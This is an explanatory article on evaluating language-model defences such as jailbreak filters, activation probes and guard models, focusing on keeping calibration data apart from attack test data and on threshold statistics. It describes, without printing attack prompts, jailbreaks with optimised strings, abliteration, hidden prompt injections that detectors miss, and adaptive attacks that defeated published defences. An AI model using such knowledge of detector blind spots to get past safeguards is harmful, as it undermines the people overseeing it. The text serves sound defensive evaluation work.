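# Keeping a model defence's calibration data apart from the attack data it is tested on

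## What a defence is calibrated on and what it is attacked with

A defence for a language model is any addition or extra training meant to stop people from getting harmful output from it. Some defences are filters that screen what users type or what the model answers. Others monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or change the model's weights so that it refuses more reliably or withstands later tampering. Developers set parts of almost every defence using examples, which are its calibration data. They then test the defence on attack data, which may be jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document that the model reads), or harmful samples on which an attacker retrains the model. If the calibration data and the attack data share material, the defence can do better in the test than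 it will against new attacks.

Suppose a filter scores each prompt between 0 and 1 and blocks every prompt above a threshold. Its developer wants to catch 95% of attacks, so she scores 100 attacks and sets the threshold at 0.62, which catches 95 of them. She then reports a detection rate of 95% on the same 100 attacks. The figure is correct, but it only restates her target. A filter that assigned scores at random would have achieved the same rate, since some threshold always has 95 of 100 scores above it.

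She then collects 100 more attacks in the same way and leaves the threshold unchanged. The filter flags 91 of them. The gap of 4 percentage points estimates the inflation, which is the reported score minus the score the defence would get on comparable data not used to calibrate it. This estimate is rough, because the filter could easily flag 88 or 94 of another 100 attacks.

### Scoring the filter

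The detection rate, the share of attacks that a detector flags, is 95% on the old attacks and 91% on the new ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, so a filter that blocks 6 of 200 harmless prompts has a rate of 3%. Neither rate is much use without the other. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, used a language model to judge suspicious prompts and set a threshold at which it missed none of the attacks in their calibration data. At that threshold it also flagged 98.6% of the harmless prompts.

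The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the harmful result despite the defence. Five of the old attacks get past the filter. The model refuses two of them on its own and answers three, so the attack success rate is 3%. Deciding what counts as a harmful answer is itself a source of error. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm (*Beyond AUROC*).

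AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. The 100 old attacks and 200 harmless prompts make 20,000 pairs. If the attack has the higher score in 19,600 of them, the AUC is 0.98. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a developer who picks the threshold on the test attacks can inflate the detection rate but not the AUC. Training the detector on the test attacks can inflate both.

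A detector can have a high AUC and still catch very few attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, on Llama-2. One of the attacks was SAA, a jailbreak that puts a request into a template and adds an optimised string of characters. The AUC was 0.942, but with a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, MTK caught only 11.4% of the SAA prompts. Loosening the threshold raised the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and the detection rate to 100%. In a case like this, anyone who uses the test attacks to set the threshold can report almost any detection rate with only a small increase in false alarms.

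### The parts that data can set

Working defences have more to adjust than the invented filter, which has only one adjustable number. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes at Google DeepMind, which are small classifiers that read a Gemini model's activations and pick out prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The researchers fitted the probes' weights on labelled training prompts and chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on validation prompts. They also trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed that did best in validation. For comparison, they ran guard models, which are language models that classify an input according to a written prompt. The adjustable part of a guard model is its prompt, and they tried eight others before staying with the first.

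Other defences depend on a direction in activation space. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration, an attack that stops a model from refusing by finding and removing the direction along which refused prompts differ from answered ones. Finding such a direction requires examples of harmful and harmless prompts, and different examples can give a different direction.

Scores can also need rescaling. Lan and colleagues divided the raw scores of Prompt Guard 2, a ready-made prompt-injection classifier, by a fitted constant called the temperature to make its probabilities less extreme. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, also used released prompt-injection detectors unchanged, and set only a threshold for each so that 99% of the harmless prompts in one dataset scored below it.

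In MTK, a less obvious part set by data is the bank of stored prompts, which is not trained but affects every score. Defences against harmful fine-tuning have the most parts set by data, because the developer retrains the protected model itself. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), this retraining uses 4,972 samples, which set every weight it changes.

### Three meanings of calibration

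In the narrow sense, calibration means setting a threshold or score scale on an otherwise finished defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for setting Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In the broad sense, calibration data are all the examples used to fit or choose any part of the defence, including its trained weights, directions, guard prompts and best seed.

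Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish reference data from calibration data in their notation. They write a prompt's score as s(x; R), where x is the prompt and R is the "reference data" that shaped the detector. They write the threshold as τ(R, C), where C is the "calibration data" in the narrow sense. Changing C moves only the threshold, while changing R moves both the scores and the threshold.

The second kind of change can be drastic. In one experiment they replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious prompts with prompts in the style of SAA, none of them from the SAA evaluation set, and then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, the detection rate for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while swapping in ordinary malicious prompts left it at 0.2%. However, average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same swap lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4%.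 Still, the Llama-3 result shows that calibration data can determine a test's result even when the two share no prompts.

Most published evidence on overlap concerns calibration in the broad sense. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was kept out of training. AUC ignores the threshold, so this gap must come from the trained weights, though some of it may also reflect datasets that are hard for a probe trained on anything else. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, moved 20% of the test data into fine-tuning and saw the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and detection, rise by about 0.08 to 0.11. Their models were looking for vulnerabilities in code, so the figure does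 not carry over directly to defences. They also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found data leakage, their term for test data that may have reached training, in more than a fifth.

In the separate, statistical sense of the word, a classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the condition as P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p, where ŷ is the predicted label, y the true one and p̂ the confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups decisions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Even the best of the guard models that Liu, Huang and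 colleagues tested on prompts had an average error of 14.4%.

A defence's calibration error can fall a great deal without the defence catching any more attacks. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the test items and measured the effect on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, while every decision and the ranking of all confidences stayed the same. The temperature is still fitted to examples, so those examples are calibration data in the narrow sense too, and Hu was right to keep the two halves apart.

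The word "calibration" can be confusing because it refers both to setting a defence's threshold and to how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Biswas uses both senses, calibrating a threshold and then reporting that a version of Prompt Guard 2 has a calibration error of 0.06 over attacks and harmless inputs together and 0.91 on the attacks alone. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the second sense when it presents "calibrated" risk estimates. Readers cannot tell from either use of the word which examples shaped the defence.

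### The pools of data and where they can meet

An evaluation can involve five pools of data. Calibration attacks and calibration benign inputs are the attacks and harmless examples that developers use to fit or choose any part of the defence. Attack-development data are the prompts on which somebody wrote or optimised the attack, or the harmful samples for a fine-tuning attack. Evaluators measure the detection rate and the attack success rate on the attack evaluation set, and the false positive rate on the benign evaluation set. They need both evaluation sets to calculate AUC.

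Not every evaluation has all five. Setting a threshold for a target false positive rate requires only harmless inputs, as *TopoGuard* (2026) points out, so a developer with nothing else to set doesn't need calibration attacks. Practice varies even within one project. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds on WildChat, but in a two-stage system they set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which people are paid or asked to attack the model.

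Lan and colleagues lay out their data split unusually clearly. They chose the judge's prompt from three candidates on 1,000 development examples, fitted the detectors' temperatures on another 2,000, and fitted the judge's temperature on a further 1,000. They then froze everything before scoring the 47,611 held-out examples.

Two pools overlap when they share anything that matters to the test. They may share identical examples or near-duplicates, which differ only in wording or formatting. They may also share a behaviour (the harmful goal behind a prompt), an attack family (attacks made by one method or template), or a source (the dataset or collection effort behind the examples). The table lists the pairs most worth checking and whether an overlap tends to raise or lower the reported numbers.

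| Pools that overlap | Likely effect on the reported numbers |
|---|---|
| Calibration attacks and attack evaluation set | Detection rate too high, attack success rate too low; AUC too high if the overlap reached the scores and not only the threshold |
| Calibration benign inputs and benign evaluation set | False positive rate too low; AUC too high under the same condition |
| Calibration attacks and attack-development data | Detection rate too high, attack success rate too low |
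| Attack-development data and attack evaluation set | Attack success rate too high, so the defence looks worse than it is |
| Calibration benign inputs and attack evaluation set | Detection rate too low |
| Calibration attacks and benign evaluation set | False positive rate too high |

The invented developer had the plainest form of the overlap in the first row. The overlap in the third row is easy to miss because the evaluation questions can be entirely new even when the defence's training data already contained the attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports a case of this in research on harmful fine-tuning, where earlier work drew the samples for hardening the model and the samples for attacking it from the same filtered subset of BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. The paper also found overlap with the evaluation questions, and built three separate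 sets instead.

The overlap in the fourth row favours the attacker, but it is not always a mistake. Many attackers optimise a new string for every request, and a test that lets them do so reflects the real threat. The overlap is misleading only when the attack is supposed to work on requests its author never tried.

*NeuroArmor* (2026) takes its benign calibration data from a different source than the 2,925 benign examples in its evaluation. It reports no identical rows across its splits, but explicitly does not claim that the examples are unrelated in meaning. *ProbGuard* also uses different prompts for training and evaluation, but takes both sets from the same three source datasets. Whether sharing source datasets is a flaw depends on what the result is meant to show.

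Each part of a defence has its own calibration data, so a clean split for one part does not guarantee a clean split for the whole defence. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. When they combined two classifiers, however, they chose the weights that minimised the attack success rate on that same test set. This probably did little damage, because they tuned only one number and equal weights did nearly as well. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between training, validation and test, but they swept thresholds on test data to produce one set of results, for probes backed up by a language model. They disclose this and argue that sweeping one parameter does no harm.

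Examples used to set any part of a defence should stay out of its evaluation sets, so that the reported result describes how the defence will do on the attacks it is meant to stop. For broader claims, the evaluation sets should also exclude the behaviours, attack families and sources of those examples. Overlap can affect the result a lot when the shared examples were used to train weights, as the 8-point gap in Fomin's probes suggests, but evidence is limited on how much it adds when they were used only to set a threshold.

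## What has to be kept apart for which claim

How much a developer has to keep apart depends on what she wants to claim. The developer of the invented filter might claim that it stops the 100 attacks on her list, new attacks from the same families, attacks from families absent from its calibration data, or attacks by someone who has studied the filter. Every claim except the first requires keeping the calibration data apart from the test attacks, and a score that supports one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

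| Claim | What must be disjoint | What overlap does to the number | What the number still shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence stops this fixed list of attacks | Nothing | Nothing | Which attacks on the list get through |
| It stops new examples of known attack families | The examples, including near-duplicates, but not the families | Raises the detection rate | How the defence does on the tested examples; a low score is still bad news |
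| It stops unseen families or sources | The families or sources, as well as the examples | Turns the result into a score for known attacks, usually a higher one | How the defence does on known families, if the examples are new |
| It withstands an attacker who knows it | The defence must be frozen before the attacker starts, and the test must go beyond the attacks that set it | Lowers the attack success rate | That familiar attacks fail, which is a minimum requirement |

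### A fixed list of attacks

An evaluator can check whether a filter blocks 100 particular prompts by running them. It does not matter whether the same prompts were also used to set the threshold or train the weights, because the result is not an estimate for a larger group of attacks. Each prompt needs several runs, since a model may refuse it once and answer it on the next try.

Some tests deliberately reuse the attacks a defence was built to stop. When a developer patches a weakness, she can add the attack that exposed it to a regression test, which reruns old attacks after every update to confirm that they stay blocked. A failure means that an update has undone the patch. A blocklist, which stores known attack prompts and blocks exact matches, is a simpler case. If it lists 100 prompts, it catches all of them and perhaps none of the next 100, but the claim that it blocks the listed prompts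 is still true.

Regression test results become misleading when they are included in a broader score. Suppose a filter catches 80% of 150 new attacks and all 50 old ones from the regression test. The combined detection rate is 85%, and the developer could raise it further just by adding more old attacks.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on testing classifiers, mostly of images, against inputs altered to fool them. It points out that mathematical proofs of robustness generally cover a specific set of examples. Such a proof shows that no alteration below a given size will fool the classifier on those examples, but it doesn't cover any others.

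Overlap between calibration and test data usually raises a defence's score, so a low score is still informative. A filter that catches only 60% of the attacks it was trained on is unlikely to do better on new ones, unless the new ones are easier.

### New examples of known attacks

A claim about new examples requires test attacks that represent attacks nobody has seen yet. The test attacks must be different examples from the calibration attacks but come from the same distribution, meaning the same process with the same mix of sources, templates and topics.

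The statistical condition behind this is exchangeability. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines variables as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. In a test of a defence, this means that every ordering of the pooled calibration and test examples is equally likely. Exchangeable examples all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent.

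Exchangeability lets a developer set a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. Suppose the developer scores 99 calibration attacks and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new attack is exchangeable with those 99 and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even for a bad filter, though a bad filter will raise more false alarms.

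The same arithmetic applies to the developer's original threshold, which caught 95 of 100 attacks. On average, that threshold should catch about 94% or 95% of new attacks from the same distribution, so chance probably explains most of the drop to 91.

The guarantee fails if the filter was trained on the calibration attacks. A filter tends to give higher scores to the attacks it was trained on than to new ones, so a new attack is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the standard remedy of fitting the model on one half of the data and computing the calibration scores on the other. The guarantee then holds for a new point from the same distribution, even if the model fits badly and the sample is small. But it holds on average over possible calibration sets, so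 a particular threshold can do somewhat better or worse.

A developer can get exchangeable sets by shuffling one pool of attacks and splitting it in two. This works even if the pool consists of a thousand variations on one template, but the guarantee then covers only variations on that template. The released SAA prompts are close to such a pool, since they all share one underlying request and differ mainly in the optimised string. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with 850 different requests. MTK's detection rate hardly changed, from 11.4% to 11.2% on Llama-2 and from 100% to 99.9% on Mistral. The results from the narrow pool were not misleading in this case, but they could only find that out by building the wider one.

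### Different examples and a different distribution

Two datasets that share no examples can still be too similar for one claim and too different for another. Tehabsim and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with harmless prompts. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. MTK's false positive rate stayed close to 5% on unused Dolly prompts, but on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model.

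Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that with only 200 calibration prompts, the false-alarm rate should stay below about 9% in 95% of cases if chance were the only source of error. Most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than setting it on Dolly, so the problem was the source of the calibration prompts rather than their small number.

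Another reason MTK did badly here is that its bank of stored prompts includes 300 from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed those 300 from the calibration set, but the other Dolly prompts in the set still scored lower than real users' prompts because they shared a source with the stored ones. These lower scores pulled the threshold down.

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for language-model classifiers and covers phishing emails, shows that the limit on the false positive rate rises from α to α + ε when the harmless inputs in use are at a total variation distance ε from the calibration inputs. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. On Mistral, MTK's false positive rate rose from a nominal 5% to 27.2%, so the distance between Dolly and ToxicChat must be at least 0.22, apart from sampling error. Developers seldom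 know ε in advance, so the bound is more useful for explaining why a threshold failed than for predicting that it will.

### Unseen families and sources

To test a claim about new kinds of attack, the evaluator has to break exchangeability on purpose by drawing the test attacks from a distribution that played no part in setting the defence. Researchers on harmful fine-tuning similarly distinguish in-domain from cross-domain generalization.

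The same issue came up earlier in research on outlier detection, which aims to pick out inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers often calibrated a detector on one normal dataset and one outlier dataset, then tested it on further examples from the same two. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed using three datasets, calibrating each detector on normal images and one set of outliers, then measuring how well it separated normal images from a different set of outliers. They rotated the datasets through these roles in 308 experiments per method and excluded image classes shared by a pair of datasets.

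One of their methods was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the normal images from the outliers. It was almost perfect on the two datasets it was trained to separate, but with the third dataset its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Shafaei and colleagues doubt that more training outliers would solve this, because outliers are too varied for any one dataset to represent. The same worry applies to jailbreaks, and the drop in performance of Fomin's probes on held-out datasets suggests that it is justified, although that drop was much smaller.

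Removing examples shared between the calibration and test data is not enough to support a claim about new attacks. Biswas applied each detector's fixed threshold to attacks from several datasets. He found no near-duplicates across his sources, but the share of attacks that the detectors missed still ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors did badly on instructions that were hidden in documents and hijacked a model's behaviour without using harmful words, such as an order to reply in a cipher. A developer who tested only on the easier datasets could truthfully report no shared examples and a miss rate near zero.

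His check compares the evaluation datasets with one another, so it can't rule out that the companies that made the detectors trained them on some of the same material. If they did, the low miss rates may be weak evidence of how the detectors handle unseen attacks, but the high ones look even worse.

### Two claims, two numbers

A guarantee for a threshold requires test examples from the same distribution as the calibration examples, while a claim about new attacks requires test examples from a different distribution. These requirements conflict only if the developer wants one number to support both claims.

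Suppose she tests her frozen filter on 100 attacks from a family that is new to it, and it catches 60. It had already caught 91 of 100 new attacks from familiar families. Both figures are correct, and she should report them separately. Pooling the results gives 75.5%, which doesn't support a claim about either kind of attack and would change if she tested more of one kind than the other.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, monitor a stream of jailbreak prompts to detect when it comes from an unfamiliar source, meaning an attack method applied to a particular model. For each known source, they fit a measure of how far a prompt's activations lie from what is typical. They use separate calibration prompts to turn that distance into a p-value, roughly the share of the source's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. Their detector,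 Persist-3, averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if even the best-fitting known source fits badly for three steps in a row.

The guarantee is that a new prompt from a known source has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less against that source. This requires calibration prompts from the same distribution and a distance measure fixed beforehand. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. Qian and colleagues note that it does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for a whole stream, so they measured that rate and found no false alarms in 1,835 streams, each from a single known source.

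No such guarantee is possible for unknown sources, so Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and chose every threshold on the remaining methods. Persist-3 detected the switch to the unseen source in 45.8% of streams (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%). A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, did so in 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%). These intervals are wide. Qian and colleagues calculated them by resampling the attack methods rather than the prompts, which is right for a claim about new methods because the sample size is then eleven, however many prompts each method supplies.

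The results also depended heavily on which method was held out. Persist-3 detected a held-out method more often the more clearly it differed from the nearest known method, with a correlation of 0.98. An ordinary filter probably catches an attack more easily when it resembles the attacks the filter was trained on. For either kind of detector, a result on "unseen attacks" means little unless the developer names both the attacks held out and those kept.

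### Calibrating on the attacks a deployer expects

A company that knows which jailbreaks are in circulation has good reason to calibrate its filter on them. Attackers copy one another, so a filter that misses last month's most popular jailbreak is of little use, even if it catches unusual ones. Keeping calibration data apart from test attacks may therefore seem to require developers to ignore useful information.

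Two studies provide good evidence for this view. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a jailbreak detector became less accurate as jailbreaks changed, and that regular retraining let it adapt. The drift was slow enough for the detector to learn from its own labels on new data, after an initial round of human labelling. For harmless prompts, Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over to another such collection better than thresholds set on the Dolly dataset.

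The experiment with MTK's stored prompts also shows how much a deployer can gain by preparing for a particular attack. Adding prompts in the style of SAA raised SAA detection from 4.0% to 70.6% on Llama-2 and from 1.1% to 100% on Vicuna, in addition to the jump on Llama-3 described earlier. None of the added prompts came from the test set, so these results fairly measure detection of new examples of SAA.

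However, these results cover only SAA. On Mistral, the same change reduced average detection of the other eleven families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Testing MTK on SAA alone would not have revealed this drop. Calibrating on expected attacks is sensible, but the resulting score supports a claim only about those attacks. That may be the claim that matters most if the deployer has forecast the attacks correctly.

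A developer who calibrates a filter on every known attack family has no known family left for testing how it handles unseen ones. She can build extra versions of the filter, each calibrated without one family, and test each version on the family it lacks. The results then apply to her method of building filters, not to the exact filter she deploys. That is a limitation, but a much smaller one than testing the deployed filter on families used to calibrate it and calling them new.

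### Thresholds set on harmless prompts alone

If a developer sets a filter's threshold using only harmless prompts, she cannot fit it to the attacks, so she can test the filter on any attacks that were not used to train its weights. To measure the false positive rate, she still needs harmless prompts that she did not use to set the threshold.

The test attacks can also influence the threshold indirectly, through the choice of harmless prompts. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families when its threshold was set on Dolly, but 57.0% when it was set on ToxicChat. A developer who compares these two figures and then settles on Dolly has used the attacks to set the threshold, even though her calibration data contains no attacks. She would also be hiding false alarms, because the Dolly threshold flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. She can avoid this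 by choosing the harmless data before scoring any attacks, based on how closely it resembles real traffic.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The tests described so far use attacks that somebody collected without studying the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can keep trying attacks until one succeeds. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but those odds don't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for one.

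A threshold's guarantee also does not help against an attacker who writes prompts in response to the defence. The people who wrote the calibration attacks were not responding to it, so their attacks are not exchangeable with the attacker's prompts, even if the developer split her data perfectly.

In such a test, separation restricts only the developer, who must freeze the defence before the attack begins. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defence works, so he may study the calibration data freely. The developer should also state what the attacker is trying to do and what he is allowed to change, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a successful attack refutes her claim.

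Using the same attack method in training and testing can still inflate the result. Some image attacks follow the classifier's gradient, which indicates how to change an input to push the classifier towards a mistake. A classifier trained against such an attack can end up with an uninformative gradient. The attack then fails, although inputs that fool the classifier still exist and a different method may find them. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness, even if that attack was the strongest known.

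A defence can perform much better on ordinary tests than on adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

Separation is still necessary when a defence is also tested with adaptive attacks, and Fomin treats adaptive tests and tests on held-out attacks as complementary. Many attackers paste a jailbreak they found online, and the detection rate on held-out attacks is a better guide to how often they will succeed than an adaptive test is. An adaptive test also gives no false positive rate. Failure on published attacks can be decisive too. Tehabsim and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, and still found whole families of attacks that the detectors almost always missed.

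Most developers will want to train on successful adaptive attacks because they are valuable training material. Those attacks then become calibration data, so a later test on them is a regression test. A new claim of robustness requires someone to attack the updated defence from scratch.

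## Setting thresholds and choosing settings without the test attacks

Apart from the claim about a fixed list of attacks, every claim above requires the developer to finish her filter before she learns how it does on the test attacks. She can make sure of that by working in a fixed order:

1. Set the attack and benign evaluation sets aside, and develop the filter on other data. Development includes writing guard prompts, reading missed attacks and comparing versions.
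2. Fit everything that affects the scores, such as weights, stored prompts and temperatures.
3. Score harmless inputs that played no part in steps 1 and 2, and set the threshold on them.
4. Freeze the whole filter, along with the metrics and the rules for discarding bad examples.
5. Score the evaluation sets once and report the result.

The third step needs its own data because a threshold set on harmless training inputs would usually be too low and raise too many false alarms. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) used separate images for each role in a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. The detector checks whether activations in different layers of the classifier are consistent with each other, and it is fitted without attacks. The paper used 40,000 harmless images to fit the detector, 5,000 to put its two component scores on a common scale, 5,000 to set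 the threshold and 5,000 to measure false alarms.

Bugs are the most likely reason for scoring a test set twice. Lan and colleagues checked their whole protocol on 1,000 separate examples before the real run, which is an easy way to find bugs early. A developer who finds a bug after the real run should fix it and report both scores.

### The false positive rate of a threshold set on harmless inputs

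Suppose the developer scores n harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the k-th largest score. The filter flags any prompt that scores strictly above the threshold, so it flags k − 1 of her n prompts. The share of new harmless prompts it will flag depends on which n prompts she collected, but the distribution of that share is known.

Let F(s) be the share of all harmless prompts that score at most s. If the scores are continuous, F(S) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where S is the score of a random harmless prompt. The true false positive rate at a threshold T is 1 − F(T). Since T is the k-th largest of n scores, this rate has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. For that number to lie at x, k − 1 of the others must fall below x and n − k above it, so its density is proportional to x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k). This is the Beta(k, n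 − k + 1) distribution, and its mean is k/(n + 1).

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) contains the same proof, written for the share of new cases that stay below a threshold. The formula doesn't depend on the filter's quality because only the ranks of the scores matter, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains. The formula for the mean requires only that the scores be exchangeable, but the derivation of the full distribution also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one source. If scores can tie, the filter tends to flag fewer harmless inputs than the formula predicts.

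With 100 harmless prompts and the threshold at the highest score, n is 100 and k is 1. The filter flags none of the 100, so a developer who measures false alarms on the same prompts reports 0%. On new prompts, the mean false-alarm rate is 1/101, or 0.99%. The true rate exceeds x only if none of the 100 prompts is in the top-scoring fraction x of harmless prompts, which has a probability of (1 − x)^100. That probability is 5% when x is 2.95%, so one time in twenty the filter will block more than 2.95% of harmless prompts.

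With 1,000 prompts and the threshold at the tenth-largest score, the filter flags nine of them, or 0.9%. Its flag rate on new prompts still averages about 1% (10/1,001), but the level that this rate exceeds one time in twenty falls to about 1.6%.

| Harmless inputs (n) | Threshold at | Rate on the same inputs | Mean rate on new inputs | Exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | largest score | 0% | 0.99% | 2.95% |
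| 299 | largest score | 0% | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 0.9% | 1.00% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 5th largest | 0.4% | 0.50% | 0.91% |
| 10,000 | 100th largest | 0.99% | 1.00% | 1.17% |

### Protecting against an unlucky calibration set

The usual guarantee covers only the mean of this distribution, but *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that its tail determines how often a calibration sample turns out badly. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain that a company with a single expensive dataset learns little about the one threshold it will use on all its future traffic from an average over many companies with different datasets.

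A threshold that meets a false positive target on the calibration data can easily miss it on new data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 harmless examples each. On every dataset they set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless examples scored above it. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false positive rate below 5%. Setting the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Cross-validation can correct for training on the test data, but their simulation involved no training, so the rates above 5% came from chance alone.

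Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold from the start. The true rate exceeds a limit α only if fewer than k of the n calibration inputs come from the top-scoring fraction α of harmless inputs. The probability of that is

P(rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j inputs out of n. The developer takes the largest k that keeps this probability below, say, 5%. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 1%, the tenth-largest score fails with a probability of 46%, and she has to move up to the fifth-largest. With fewer than 299 prompts, even the largest score isn't strict enough. The stricter threshold will miss more attacks, which is the price of being fairly sure about the false alarms.

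Measuring the rate on new inputs adds more randomness. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the measured result follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. If the filter's threshold is the highest of 100 calibration scores and it is tested on 200 new harmless prompts, it flags none of them whenever the highest of all 300 scores belongs to a calibration prompt, which happens one time in three. Flagging none of the 200 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is well below 1%.

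### Whether attack labels improve the threshold

*TopoGuard* directly compares thresholds set with and without attacks, which bears on whether a developer loses anything by leaving attacks out. Its detectors protect systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. They look for sets of documents that are harmless individually but misleading together. To do this, they link the retrieved sentences by similarity and flag sets that fall into loosely connected clusters.

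The comparison covered four detectors on two collections of questions, with two thresholds for each detector on each collection. One threshold was the 99th percentile of scores on harmless development queries. The other also used labelled attacks. In all eight settings, the detection rates on the test data differed by at most 0.07 percentage points. For example, the main detector's rate on HotpotQA was 26.53% without attack labels and 26.55% with them.

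This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both versions aimed at the same 1% false positive rate. Once a developer has fixed that target, the harmless prompts' scores determine the threshold and the labels have almost no effect. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer uses attacks to pick the target, or picks the threshold with the best combined score. It still supports the advice to decide on a tolerable rate of false alarms first. A service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would block 1,000 of them at a 1% rate, and it can decide whether that is acceptable without any attack data.

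The frozen *TopoGuard* thresholds also worked on average for further harmless questions, with false positive rates between 0.32% and 1.36% depending on the detector and the collection. For the quarter of questions whose supporting documents were least related to each other, the rates were 1.29% to 5.42%. Users who ask that kind of question would see several times the promised rate, which would not be visible in the average.

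### How many harmless inputs, and how varied

The Beta distribution predicts how much a threshold should vary with the size of the calibration set. Yun and colleagues measured this variation on their image detector. They aimed for 5% false positives, drew 100 random calibration sets of each size, and tested every threshold on the same 5,000 held-out images.

| Calibration images | Mean false positive rate | Standard deviation, measured | Standard deviation, predicted | 95th percentile, measured |
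|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 2.15 points | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 | 1.34 | 7.04% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 5.76% |

The predictions fit well for small sets. For larger sets, the measured variation is lower than predicted, probably because Yun and colleagues drew all the sets from one pool of 5,000 images, so two sets of 2,500 shared many images. When calibrated on the whole pool, the filter flagged 279 of the 5,000 test images, or 5.58%. That is within the range expected by chance, since the calibration and test images each contribute a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points.

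Setting the threshold on more clean images does not help when the harmless inputs change. The threshold set on clean images flagged 5.22% of images with altered brightness, 6.46% of blurred images, 35.00% of images with added noise and 78.78% of coarsely pixelated images. Resetting only the threshold, using harmless images with the same alteration, brought all four rates back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

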